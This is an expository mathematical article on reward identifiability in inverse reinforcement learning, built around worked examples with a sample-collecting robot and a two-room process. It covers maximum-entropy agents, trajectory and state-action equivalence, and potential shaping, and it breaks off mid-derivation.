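# Strong and weak identifiability of rewards in finite Markov decision processes

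## What does learning a reward from demonstrations try to recover?

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a number for each thing an agent can do in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer has records of an agent's behaviour, assumes that the agent acts well by some reward, and tries to infer that reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to Kalman's 1964 question of whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control policies, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from choices.

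Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Identifiability is the extent to which behaviour narrows down the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak form, in which behaviour fixes the total reward of whole courses of action, from a strong form, in which it fixes the reward of each step. Both forms depend on a particular model of the environment and a particular model of the agent.

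### A small decision process

A finite Markov decision process describes an agent that makes a sequence of decisions in an environment with finitely many states and actions. For example, a robot that collects samples is either at its dock or in the field, and in both places it can stay or go.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | stay | dock | 0 |
| dock | go | field | −1 |
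| field | stay | field | 2 |
| field | go | dock | 0 |

Each row is a state-action pair (s,a), and the reward r(s,a) depends only on that pair. The transition probability P(s'|s,a) is the chance of arriving in state s' after taking action a in state s. For this robot, all these probabilities are 0 or 1. If its wheels slipped one time in ten on the way out, P(field|dock, go) would be 0.9 and P(dock|dock, go) would be 0.1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A process also has a distribution over starting states, and this robot always starts at the dock.

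The horizon H is the number of decisions, made at times t = 0, 1, …, H − 1. (Kim and colleagues count from 0 to T, so their T is H − 1.) With H = 3, a trajectory is a sequence of three state-action pairs, such as (dock, go), (field, stay), (field, stay). A trajectory is feasible if some way of acting produces it with positive probability from a possible starting state. The robot has eight feasible trajectories, one for each sequence of three actions. No feasible trajectory begins (dock, stay), (field, stay), because staying at the dock never brings the robot to the field.

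The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_(H−1),a_(H−1)),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The trajectory above has return −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 if γ = 1, and −1 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 2.42 if γ = 0.9. (The numbers below all use γ = 1.) Finally, a policy π_t(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a when it is in state s at time t.

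### Copying the agent, or predicting it elsewhere

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for finite Markov decision processes and gave two reasons to study it. A learner may want to acquire an expert's skill, or a scientist may want to know what reward a natural system is optimising. These aims have quite different requirements.

If the goal is imitation, the inferred reward need not be the expert's own, as long as reinforcement learning on it reproduces the expert's behaviour in the same environment. An imitator can also skip the reward and fit the policy directly to recorded states and actions. Kim and colleagues justify inferring a reward on the grounds that estimating it sometimes takes fewer demonstrations than estimating the policy.

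Someone who wants to explain an agent, or to predict what it will do when circumstances change, is trying to recover the reward itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly ever varied the rate, so past data could not show directly how people would respond to a lower one. Economists therefore estimated consumers' preferences from the cars they bought and traded under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on fuel, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Copying the old buying pattern could not have produced this forecast, because the pattern changes with the tax. A learned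 reward that is good enough to reproduce the observed behaviour may still fail to predict behaviour under new conditions.

### Why a perfect agent gives so little away

Suppose the robot is perfectly optimal, and the observer sees it go out at once and stay out, every time. Write w and x for the unknown rewards of staying and going at the dock, y and z for those of staying and going in the field. The observed trajectory has return x + 2y, and optimality means that none of the other seven feasible trajectories does better. The seven inequalities boil down to four:

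y ≥ w, y ≥ z, x + 2y ≥ 3w, 2y ≥ x + z.

The true rewards (0, −1, 2, 0) satisfy them, as do (0, 0, 1000, 0), (5, 5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The last two are constant, so all eight trajectories have the same return and whatever the robot does is optimal.

The same problem arises beyond the robot example. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The conditions are again linear inequalities, and a constant reward satisfies all of them with equality. They called the existence of so many candidate rewards "degeneracy", and proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a usable answer for imitation, but it adds no evidence about which candidate is the agent's actual reward.

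Observing the same agent in new environments can rule out other candidate rewards, but not a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent between all policies in every environment, so any behaviour the observer sees is optimal for it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an agent with zero reward must therefore misidentify some agents that do have preferences, since both can behave identically.

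Excluding constant rewards is not enough, because less trivial rewards can also explain the demonstrations without being the true reward. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that give a positive value to the observed action in each state and zero to any other. (The positive value should be the same in every state, or the agent might take an action with zero reward to reach a state with a higher one.) For the robot, suppose that going from the dock and staying in the field each give a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. This reward reproduces the robot's behaviour exactly. But if a barrier is put up so that "go" at the dock leaves the robot at the dock, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Under its true reward, the robot would stay put, because the attempt loses 1 and gains nothing. Under the other reward, it would drive at the barrier three times in a row.

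The problem arises because an optimal choice shows only which action is best, not by how much. Rawat and Rust point out that typically a single action attains the maximum, so an optimal agent takes that action with certainty, and a small change in the reward has no effect on behavior unless it changes which action is best. This certainty also fits the data poorly, since people and animals do not always act the same way in the same recorded situation.

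### The maximum-entropy agent

Much of the literature therefore works with an agent whose choices are random in a disciplined way. A maximum-entropy agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + λ Ent(π_t(·|s_t)) ) ],

where the sum runs over t = 0 to H − 1, the expectation is over the trajectories that its policy produces, and Ent(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a) is the entropy of its choice. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ > 0 sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. (Kim and colleagues set λ = 1 and leave the entropy term undiscounted; at γ = 1 their objective and this one agree.)

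Economists explain such random-looking behaviour without assuming a taste for randomness. In their models, the agent sees things that the analyst does not, such as a temporary inconvenience attached to one of the options, so its definite choice looks random to the analyst. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for an infinite horizon that if these hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum-entropy agent with λ = 1. The two therefore cannot be distinguished from any record of states and actions. This choice model is still an assumption about the demonstrator, and an observer who applies it to an agent that behaves differently will get a definite reward with no warning that it is wrong.

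The solution starts from a single choice in which action a has value x_a, counting both its immediate reward and what follows. The agent picks probabilities q_a to maximise Σ_a q_a x_a − λ Σ_a q_a log q_a. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the objective, so x_a − λ log q_a is the same for every action. Hence q_a is proportional to exp(x_a/λ), and substituting this into the objective gives a maximum of λ log Σ_a exp(x_a/λ).

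An agent with many decisions solves a chain of such problems, from the last to the first. Let V_t(s) be the most it can expect from time t onward in state s, entropy included, and let Q_t(s,a) be the same quantity for an agent that has just committed itself to action a, before counting the entropy of that choice. Take the terminal value V_H(s), the value of the state reached after the last decision, to be zero. Then for t = H − 1 down to 0:

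Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_(t+1)(s')

V_t(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ)

These two lines are the soft Bellman equations. In the ordinary Bellman equations, V_t(s) is the maximum of Q_t(s,a) over actions a. The soft equations replace this maximum with a smooth approximation. At time t in state s, the agent then takes action a with probability

π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ).

Since the exponential is never zero, the agent takes every action with positive probability.

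Suppose the robot is at the dock with one decision left and λ = 1. Nothing follows, so Q is just the reward, which is 0 for staying and −1 for going. The exponentials of these values are 1 and 0.368, which sum to 1.368, so the robot stays with probability 0.73 and goes with probability 0.27. The value is log 1.368 = 0.31, which matches the sum of the expected reward, −0.27, and the entropy, 0.58. With λ = 0.25 the robot would go less than 2 per cent of the time, and with λ = 5 about 45 per cent. As λ approaches zero, the robot's behaviour approaches that of the perfect agent.

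So we can calculate from the probabilities how much better staying is than going, which we can't do from the perfect agent's choices. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, and this is the difference in value between staying and going.

The same calculation, carried back two more steps, gives different behaviour at the same dock:

| Decisions left | V at dock | V in field | Probability of "go" at dock | Probability of "stay" in field |
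|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 4.15 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 6.16 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The reward is the same in every row, but the later the robot moves to the field, the less time it has to collect reward there. A trip on the last decision earns a reward of −1 and nothing more, while a trip on the first leaves two decisions that earn 2 each. With a finite horizon, the best policy therefore depends on the time left as well as on the state, which is why π, Q and V carry the index t. With an infinite horizon, which Cao and colleagues mostly study, the time left is the same after every step, so the index is unnecessary.

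Kim and colleagues use this agent to show that rewards can be identifiable, although the constant-reward example tends to suggest that they never are. Under a constant reward, the maximum-entropy robot would stay or go with equal probability at every decision, so an observer who has seen probabilities of 0.84, 0.69 and 0.27 can rule out a constant reward.

### What an observer could know at best

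Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data would be enough to determine an unknown parameter, which is a separate problem from having a finite sample. A statistical model assigns a probability distribution to each value of the parameter, and the parameter is identifiable if different values always give different distributions. If someone always weighs two parcels together on a noisy scale, for example, enough weighings will determine their total weight to any precision, but not the weight of each parcel.

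In inverse reinforcement learning, the parameter is the reward and the data are trajectories. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, γ, H and λ. The observer needs to know λ because doubling both the rewards and λ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose the observer also knows the exact distribution of trajectories, as if from infinitely many demonstrations. This determines the policy at every state and time the agent can reach, since the share of visits on which the agent takes an action converges to the probability of that action. The remaining question is which rewards could have produced that policy.

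Taking logarithms in the formula for π_t and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_(t+1)(s').

The observer knows everything on the right except the values V, so behaviour would determine the reward if V were also known. If the reward may change over time, behaviour doesn't constrain these values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a lemma showing that, for any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of V_0, …, V_(H−1) with terminal value zero, exactly one time-varying reward fits. A reward that stays the same over time requires the right-hand side to be equal at every t, which rules out most choices of V.

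For the robot with three decisions, the test determines the rewards up to an added constant. On the last decision, the choice probabilities show that the reward for staying exceeds the reward for going by 1 at the dock and by 2 in the field. Comparing the dock with the field requires the decision before, when the robot at the dock goes with probability 0.69 although the reward for going is 1 lower. This probability implies that being in the field with one decision left is worth 1.81 more than being at the dock, so the reward for staying in the field must be exactly 2 higher than the reward for staying at the dock. If staying at the dock has reward c, the four rewards in the order of the table are c, c − 1, c + 2 and c.

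No demonstration can reveal the number c, because adding c to every reward raises the return of every trajectory by the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)), and so gives the agent no reason to act differently. An observer can therefore recover at most a class of rewards. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of rewards equally compatible with the feedback the feasible set, and use the term partial identifiability when the feedback is not informative enough to single out the target reward.

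The size of the class depends on the environment and the horizon as well as on the agent. Suppose the same robot starts at the dock and makes a single decision, staying with probability 0.73, after which the episode ends. Only two trajectories are now feasible, and the observer knows that the return of one exceeds that of the other by 1. The observer knows nothing about the rewards in the field, which could be 2 and 0, or a million and minus a million, without changing how the robot behaves at the dock.

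## What do weak and strong identifiability mean?

The example of the robot with a single decision shows that an observer can know an agent's preferences among whole courses of action without knowing all the rewards behind them. Kim and colleagues define weak and strong identifiability to capture this gap, using two ways in which a pair of rewards can be equivalent.

### Equal returns and equal rewards

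Take two candidate rewards r and r̂ for the same process, and let d(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) be the difference between them. Write r(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ under r. Since a return is a sum, the two returns of τ differ by the discounted sum of d along it:

r̂(τ) − r(τ) = d(s_0,a_0) + γ d(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^(H−1) d(s_(H−1),a_(H−1)).

Call this sum d(τ). The rewards r and r̂ are trajectory equivalent if each possible starting state s_0 has a number c(s_0) such that

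d(τ) = c(s_0) for every feasible trajectory τ from s_0.

In words, changing r to r̂ moves all the returns from a given starting state by the same amount. The two rewards then agree on the order of those trajectories and also on the gaps between them. (Doubling a reward preserves the order but not the gaps, so in general r and 2r are not trajectory equivalent.)

The rewards are state-action equivalent if there is one number c such that

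d(s,a) = c for every state s and every action a.

This condition covers every pair, including those that the agent never gets the chance to visit.

A process with two rooms, A and B, shows how the conditions differ. In each room an agent can take action x or y, and either action takes it to the other room. The reward r̂ adds 5 to both rewards in A and subtracts 5 from both rewards in B.

| State-action pair | r | r̂ |
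|---|---|---|
| (A, x) | 1 | 6 |
| (A, y) | 0 | 5 |
| (B, x) | 2 | −3 |
| (B, y) | 0 | −5 |

The agent starts in A and makes two decisions, with γ = 1 and λ = 1. It acts once in each room whichever actions it chooses, so the 5 and the −5 cancel.

| Trajectory | Return under r | Return under r̂ | Probability under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, x), (B, x) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.644 |
| (A, x), (B, y) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 0.087 |
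| (A, y), (B, x) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.237 |
| (A, y), (B, y) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.032 |

The agent's action doesn't affect where it goes next, so the probability of each action depends only on the gap between the two actions' rewards in the current room. That gap is 1 in A, so the agent takes x there with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. In B the gap is 2, so the probability of x is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. The product of these two probabilities is 0.644. The reward r̂ has the same gaps, so it gives the same probabilities.

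The two rewards are therefore trajectory equivalent, with c(A) = 0, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. They are not state-action equivalent, because d is 5 in one room and −5 in the other.

r and r̂ would still lead to very different behaviour if the environment changed. Suppose someone adds a hallway where the agent chooses, without penalty, the room in which it will make its one remaining decision. The agent would choose B with probability 0.69 under r, but with probability of about 0.0001 under r̂.

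Any other constant could replace the 5. Adding any constant a to the rewards in A and any constant b to those in B shifts all four returns by a + γb, because every feasible trajectory visits A first and B second.

### Identifiability up to an equivalence

The usual statistical definition of identifiability is too strict for rewards, because no demonstration can reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward. Kim and colleagues instead define identifiability up to an equivalence relation.

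Let p_r be the distribution of trajectories that an agent with reward r produces. What Kim and colleagues call an MDP model is the family of these distributions, one for each r in a set R of candidate rewards, with everything else held fixed. The model is identifiable up to a given equivalence relation if, for all r and r̂ in R,

r and r̂ are equivalent if and only if p_r = p_r̂.

Weak identifiability is identifiability up to trajectory equivalence, and strong identifiability is identifiability up to state-action equivalence.

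Both directions of the "if and only if" matter. If equal behaviour implies equivalence, an observer who knows p_r can work out which class the true reward belongs to. The converse, that equivalent rewards produce equal behaviour, ensures that the class contains no rewards the observer could tell apart. With unlimited demonstrations from a weakly identifiable model, the observer learns the difference in return between any two feasible trajectories from the same starting state. If the model is strongly identifiable, the observer learns the difference in reward between any two state-action pairs.

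The two-room model is weakly identifiable. Both actions in a room lead to the same place, so the agent's choice probabilities determine the difference in reward between x and y in that room. Any reward that produces the same behaviour therefore differs from r by one constant in A and one constant in B, which makes it trajectory equivalent to r. The model is not strongly identifiable, because the two constants need not be equal.

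The robot that starts at the dock does better, and two decisions are enough. Its transitions are deterministic and it has one starting state, and Kim and colleagues prove that every maximum-entropy model of this kind is weakly identifiable. So if r̂ produces the same behaviour as r, then d(τ) is the same for all four feasible trajectories. At γ = 1 this means that

2d(dock, stay) = d(dock, stay) + d(dock, go) = d(dock, go) + d(field, stay) = d(dock, go) + d(field, go).

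The first equality gives d(dock, stay) = d(dock, go), and the last gives d(field, stay) = d(field, go). The middle one then gives d(dock, stay) = d(field, stay). All four differences are equal, so r and r̂ are state-action equivalent and the model is strongly identifiable. An observer can compare the two places because the robot can spend both decisions at the dock or one in each place, a choice the agent in the two rooms never has.

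With only one decision, the robot's model is weakly but not strongly identifiable because the robot never acts in the field. In the two rooms, every state-action pair appears on some feasible trajectory, but the observer still cannot compare the rooms.

Both definitions concern all the rewards in R, so identifiability is a property of the model, not of one demonstrator. For the maximum-entropy agent with R containing every possible reward, this distinction makes little difference, because Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning True Objectives* that the differences d that leave behaviour unchanged are the same whatever the true reward is. If one reward has an undetectable alternative, so does every other.

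A smaller R can help identify r. For example, if the observer of the two rooms already knows that y is always worth 0, no constant can be added in either room, so the agent's behaviour determines r completely.

### Feasible trajectories and observed ones

Trajectory equivalence is a condition on all feasible trajectories, but an observer sees only those the agent produces. For a maximum-entropy agent, the two sets coincide in the long run. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, each action and each transition. If the trajectory is feasible, its starting state and transitions all have positive probability, and a maximum-entropy agent gives every action positive probability. The product is therefore positive, so the agent eventually produces the trajectory.

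It may be much later. The rarest trajectory in the two rooms, (A, y), (B, y), appears about once in 31 demonstrations. If the rewards were five times larger, with λ still at 1, it would appear about once in 3.3 million.

The definitions assume that each reward gives a single trajectory distribution. This assumption can fail for a perfectly optimal agent, because an agent that only maximises expected return may have several optimal policies. Kim and colleagues therefore restrict the definitions to objectives with a unique optimal policy.

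Behaviour reveals choices only in states that the agent can reach, so Shehab and colleagues call two rewards policy equivalent if they lead to the same choice probabilities at every time in every state that some policy can reach at that time. This condition is equivalent to p_r = p_r̂ because, in a known environment, these probabilities determine the distribution of trajectories and vice versa. Weak identifiability therefore means that policy equivalence is the same as trajectory equivalence, and strong identifiability means that it is the same as state-action equivalence.

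### Why strong identifiability implies weak

For a maximum-entropy agent with a fixed horizon, the three kinds of equivalence form a chain:

state-action equivalent ⇒ trajectory equivalent ⇒ policy equivalent.

State-action equivalence implies trajectory equivalence because adding a constant c to every reward changes every return by the same amount, c(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)).

The step from trajectory to policy equivalence uses the agent's objective. Under reward r, a policy π has the score

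J_r(π) = E_π[r(τ)] + f(π),

where f(π) is λ times the expected entropy of the agent's choices. (It makes no difference here whether the entropy term is discounted, as long as it does not involve the reward.) If r and r̂ are trajectory equivalent, then r̂(τ) = r(τ) + c(s_0) on every trajectory that any policy can produce, so

J_r̂(π) = J_r(π) + E[c(s_0)].

The last term is an average over starting states, which the agent does not choose, so it changes every policy's score by the same amount. Any policy that is best under r is therefore also best under r̂. This is also why trajectory equivalence allows a different constant for each starting state.

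For the two rewards to produce the same behaviour, the best policy must also be unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a positive weight on entropy leaves exactly one policy that is optimal from every state at every time. Their setting has a finite horizon and possibly infinite sets of states and actions. The score J_r counts only what happens after the actual starting states, so several policies can tie for the best score. But Shehab and colleagues point out that tied policies differ only in states that the agent cannot reach, which proves the second step.

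Kim and colleagues call a model proper if trajectory equivalence implies equal behaviour. The argument above shows that maximum-entropy models are proper. It also applies to any objective of the form "expected return plus a term that does not depend on the reward", provided the best policy is unique.

Trajectory equivalent rewards do not lead to the same behaviour for every conceivable agent. Suppose the agent in the two rooms values return only up to a cap of 2, and also values randomness as before. With returns of 3, 1, 2 and 0, it has some reason to prefer x. Adding 2 to every reward changes the returns to 7, 5, 6 and 4. These are all above the cap, so the agent takes x and y with equal probability. The old and new rewards are trajectory equivalent but lead to different behaviour, so the model is not proper.

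In a proper model, strong identifiability implies weak identifiability. If two rewards produce the same behaviour in a strongly identifiable model, they are state-action equivalent, and therefore trajectory equivalent. Conversely, if two rewards are trajectory equivalent, they produce the same behaviour because the model is proper. Two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when they are trajectory equivalent, which is the definition of weak identifiability.

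The implications in the chain do not generally hold in reverse. The two-room example shows that trajectory equivalence does not imply state-action equivalence. Policy equivalence also may not imply trajectory equivalence when transitions are random. If chance alone decides which state comes next, a higher reward in one of the possible next states changes some returns without changing any choice.

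### When trajectories differ in length

The proof that equal rewards give equal returns assumes that every trajectory has H decisions. Without this assumption, a constant added to every reward is counted more times on a long trajectory than on a short one.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) uses a grid to illustrate the problem. The agent loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, where the episode ends. The paper points out that if the reward per step is raised to +1, an optimal agent avoids the goal instead of heading for it.

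*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small environments for testing algorithms that learn from demonstrations, includes two tasks with the same structure. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state, which ends the episode. One task gives a reward of +1 at every step and the other gives −1. These rewards differ by a constant, but the best policy is to keep alternating in the first task and to end the episode in the second.

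Suppose a maximum-entropy agent chooses between a route of one step and a route of three steps, with no further choices on the way, and λ = γ = 1. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −1 and −3, and the agent takes the short route with probability 0.88. With a reward of +1 per step, the returns are 1 and 3, and this probability falls to 0.12.

The definitions can accommodate early endings if we treat the end as a state in which the agent remains, with reward 0, until it has used up all H decisions. Every trajectory then has the same length, and state-action equivalence applies to the end state like any other. In the example with two routes, the short route has return −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 and the long one has return −3. Adding 2 to every reward, including that of the end state, gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and 3. The short route's return is still higher by 2, so the agent behaves as before. The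 earlier shift changed the agent's behaviour because it left out the end state.

According to *DERAIL*, many implementations of imitation learning make the same omission by wrongly giving terminal states a value of zero. This biases the agent towards ending episodes early or prolonging them, depending on the sign of the learned reward elsewhere. A reward that is correct up to a constant is therefore unsafe to use in such an implementation, even in the original environment.

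An observer who actually knows that the end is worth 0 can also infer the constant from behaviour, because the constant then affects behaviour. If each step has an unknown reward q, the returns of the two routes are q and 3q, and the log odds of taking the short route are −2q. Odds of 0.88 to 0.12 have a logarithm of about 2, so q is about −1.

### One constant for all starting states

Trajectory equivalence compares only trajectories that begin in the same state. Shehab and colleagues add a stricter relation, strong trajectory equivalence, which requires d(τ) to equal the same constant c for all feasible trajectories, wherever they begin. A model is almost-strongly identifiable if policy equivalence coincides with strong trajectory equivalence. An observer of such a model can also compare returns across starting states to tell how much better one is for the agent than another.

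State-action equivalence implies the new relation, because the shift c(1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1)) does not depend on where a trajectory starts. The new relation in turn implies ordinary trajectory equivalence. For the maximum-entropy agent, strong identifiability therefore implies almost-strong identifiability, which implies weak identifiability. If there is only one starting state, almost-strong and weak identifiability are the same.

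Suppose the agent in the two-room example can start in either room, each with positive probability. As before, its behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant a in room A and a constant b in room B. With two decisions and γ = 1, it acts once in each room wherever it starts, so all returns shift by a + b. The model is therefore almost-strongly identifiable, but still not strongly identifiable.

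With three decisions, an agent that starts in A acts there twice and in B once, so its returns shift by 2a + b. If it starts in B, its returns shift by a + 2b. These shifts are equal only if a = b, and the model is now only weakly identifiable. With the rewards from the table, the best return under r is 4 from A and 5 from B, while under r̂ it is 9 from A and 0 from B. The agent behaves identically under both, so an observer cannot tell which room it would rather start in.

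Discounting has the same effect even with two decisions. The return shifts by a + γb starting from A and by b + γa starting from B, and for γ below 1 these shifts are equal only if a = b.

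## When do demonstrations determine the return of every trajectory?

Kim and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that a maximum-entropy model with deterministic transitions and one starting state is weakly identifiable for any horizon, discount factor and set of candidate rewards. With random transitions, some models are weakly identifiable and others are not.

### Deterministic transitions

Suppose first that the agent discounts its rewards but not the entropy term, as in Kim and colleagues' objective. With one starting state and deterministic transitions, the actions settle the whole trajectory, so its probability is a product of choice probabilities:

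p(τ) = π_0(a_0|s_0) π_1(a_1|s_1) … π_(H−1)(a_(H−1)|s_(H−1)).

The logarithm of p(τ) is therefore the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities. This means that the expected entropy of the agent's successive choices equals the entropy of its distribution over trajectories, and its objective becomes

Σ_τ p(τ) r(τ) − λ Σ_τ p(τ) log p(τ).

This is the problem of a single maximum-entropy choice, with whole trajectories in place of actions. The solution has the same form as before:

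p_r(τ) = exp(r(τ)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)/λ) over all feasible trajectories.

The agent can produce this distribution by picking its actions one at a time, knowing only the state and the time, because a return is a sum. The rewards already collected multiply the weight of every continuation by the same factor, which cancels out of the probability of the next action.

The theorem now takes one line. For any two feasible trajectories τ and τ',

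r(τ) − r(τ') = λ (log p_r(τ) − log p_r(τ')).

If r̂ leads to the same trajectory distribution as r, it has the same differences between returns, so the two rewards are trajectory equivalent. Conversely, trajectory-equivalent rewards lead to the same distribution because maximum-entropy models are proper. In the two-room example, the trajectories with returns 3 and 1 have probabilities 0.644 and 0.087, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2, the difference between their returns.

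For the robot with three decisions, Z is the sum of eight exponentials, which is 27.8. Its logarithm, 3.32, is the value at the dock with three decisions left. The robot's choices depend on the time left, but in Kim and colleagues' notation a policy is one distribution over actions for each state, with no time index. No policy of that kind produces the exponential distribution for this robot, so their proof requires policies that can vary with time, such as those Shehab and colleagues use.

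### When the agent discounts entropy too

The exponential formula fails for an agent that discounts entropy along with reward. In the two-room example, x and y still give rewards of 1 and 0 in A and 2 and 0 in B, but now γ = 0.5. Taking x and then y has return 1 + 0 = 1, and taking y and then x has return 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the formula makes the two trajectories equally likely. But an agent that discounts both terms weighs reward against entropy in the same proportion at every step, so it takes x with the same probabilities as without discounting, 0.731 in A and 0.881 in B. The first trajectory therefore has probability 0.087 and the second 0.237.

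The observer can still recover the returns by weighting the logarithms. The soft Bellman equations give

λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + γ V_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − V_t(s_t)

when the next state is certain. Multiply this by γ^t and add up over the trajectory. Each value V_t(s_t) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the value at the start and the terminal value, which is zero. What remains is

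r(τ) = V_0(s_0) + λ Σ_t γ^t log π_t(a_t|s_t).

In the example, the weighted sum is log 0.731 + 0.5 log 0.119 = −1.38 for x and then y, and log 0.269 + 0.5 log 0.881 = −1.38 for y and then x, so the observer correctly concludes that the returns are equal. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a lemma about a "discounted likelihood" of trajectories, which also simplifies when the transitions and the starting state are deterministic.

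The last equation also shows that the theorem holds without assuming a single starting state. If there are several, the unknown V_0(s_0) can differ between them, but trajectory equivalence allows a separate constant for each. Every maximum-entropy model with deterministic transitions is therefore weakly identifiable.

### Which changes of reward leave behaviour unchanged

With random transitions, the probability of a trajectory depends on chance as well as on choices, and the sum above no longer collapses so neatly. A more general starting point is a description of all the changes d = r̂ − r that leave behaviour the same. Two rewards are policy equivalent exactly when there are functions Φ_0, …, Φ_(H−1) of states, with Φ_H = 0, such that

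d(s,a) = Φ_t(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) Φ_(t+1)(s')

for every time t, every state s reachable at t and every action a.

To prove one direction, suppose r and r̂ lead to the same choice probabilities, and let V and V̂ be the agent's values under each. Earlier we wrote the reward as λ log π_t(a|s) plus the current value minus the discounted expected next value. If we subtract this expression for r from the one for r̂, the logarithms cancel, and the formula follows with Φ_t = V̂_t − V_t.

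In the other direction, suppose the formula holds. After the last decision, both agents have terminal value zero. Working backwards, if V̂_(t+1) = V_(t+1) + Φ_(t+1) on the states reachable at t + 1, then

Q̂_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + d(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) (V_(t+1)(s') + Φ_(t+1)(s')) = Q_t(s,a) + Φ_t(s).

All the actions in a state gain the same amount Φ_t(s), so their probabilities do not change, and V̂_t = V_t + Φ_t.

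A change of this form is called potential shaping. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and co-workers showed in 1999 that it preserves the optimal policies of an ordinary reward maximiser. Φ is like height in a landscape. The agent's reward changes with the drop it expects on its next step, and no route between two points gains more than another on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the equivalence for infinite sets of states and actions too, where rewards may also differ in any way on events of probability zero. The same changes d preserve behaviour if the agent leaves entropy undiscounted, so the results in this section do not depend on whether entropy is discounted.

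A family Φ is admissible if the right-hand side of the formula gives the same d(s,a) at every time when s is reachable. This condition is necessary because the reward does not change over time. At the last decision, Φ_H = 0, so d(s,a) = Φ_(H−1)(s), which does not depend on a. An admissible family therefore changes the rewards of all actions by the same amount in any state the agent can occupy at that point.

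### Returns and luck

Now add up d along a trajectory, with the discounts, as before. The result is

d(τ) = Φ_0(s_0) + Σ_t γ^(t+1) [ Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Σ_s' P(s'|s_t,a_t) Φ_(t+1)(s') ],

where the sum runs over t = 0 to H − 2. Each bracket compares the state that actually followed with the average over the states that could have followed. Its mean is zero, whatever the agent does.

So for every policy, the expected value of d(τ) from a given starting state is Φ_0(s_0). Even in a random environment, the demonstrations therefore determine the difference in *expected* return between any two policies that begin in the same state. But they may not determine how each policy's return is divided between lucky and unlucky outcomes.

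Assume γ > 0 and let the set R contain every reward. The model is weakly identifiable exactly when

for every admissible Φ, every t < H − 1, every state s reachable at t and every action a, Φ_(t+1) has the same value in all the states that can follow s and a.

If this condition holds, every bracket is zero and d(τ) = Φ_0(s_0) on all feasible trajectories from s_0, which is trajectory equivalence. Conversely, suppose d(τ) is constant on those trajectories. Its mean is Φ_0(s_0), so the brackets must add up to zero on every feasible trajectory. Averaging this sum over everything after time t + 1 removes the later brackets, so the brackets up to that point also add up to zero. This holds for every t, so each bracket is zero and no possible successor differs from the average.

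With deterministic transitions, each state-action pair has only one successor, so the condition holds automatically. If the reward could change over time, every Φ would be admissible, and a single random transition before the last decision would prevent weak identifiability. Models with random transitions can be weakly identifiable only because the reward stays the same while the time left changes.

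Consider the robot whose wheels slip one time in ten on the way out of the dock. Give it two decisions, with γ = 1. It can be at the dock or in the field for its last decision, so d(dock, stay) = d(dock, go) = Φ_1(dock), and d is likewise Φ_1(field) for both actions in the field. At the first decision, the formula requires

d(dock, stay) = Φ_0(dock) − Φ_1(dock)

d(dock, go) = Φ_0(dock) − 0.9 Φ_1(field) − 0.1 Φ_1(dock).

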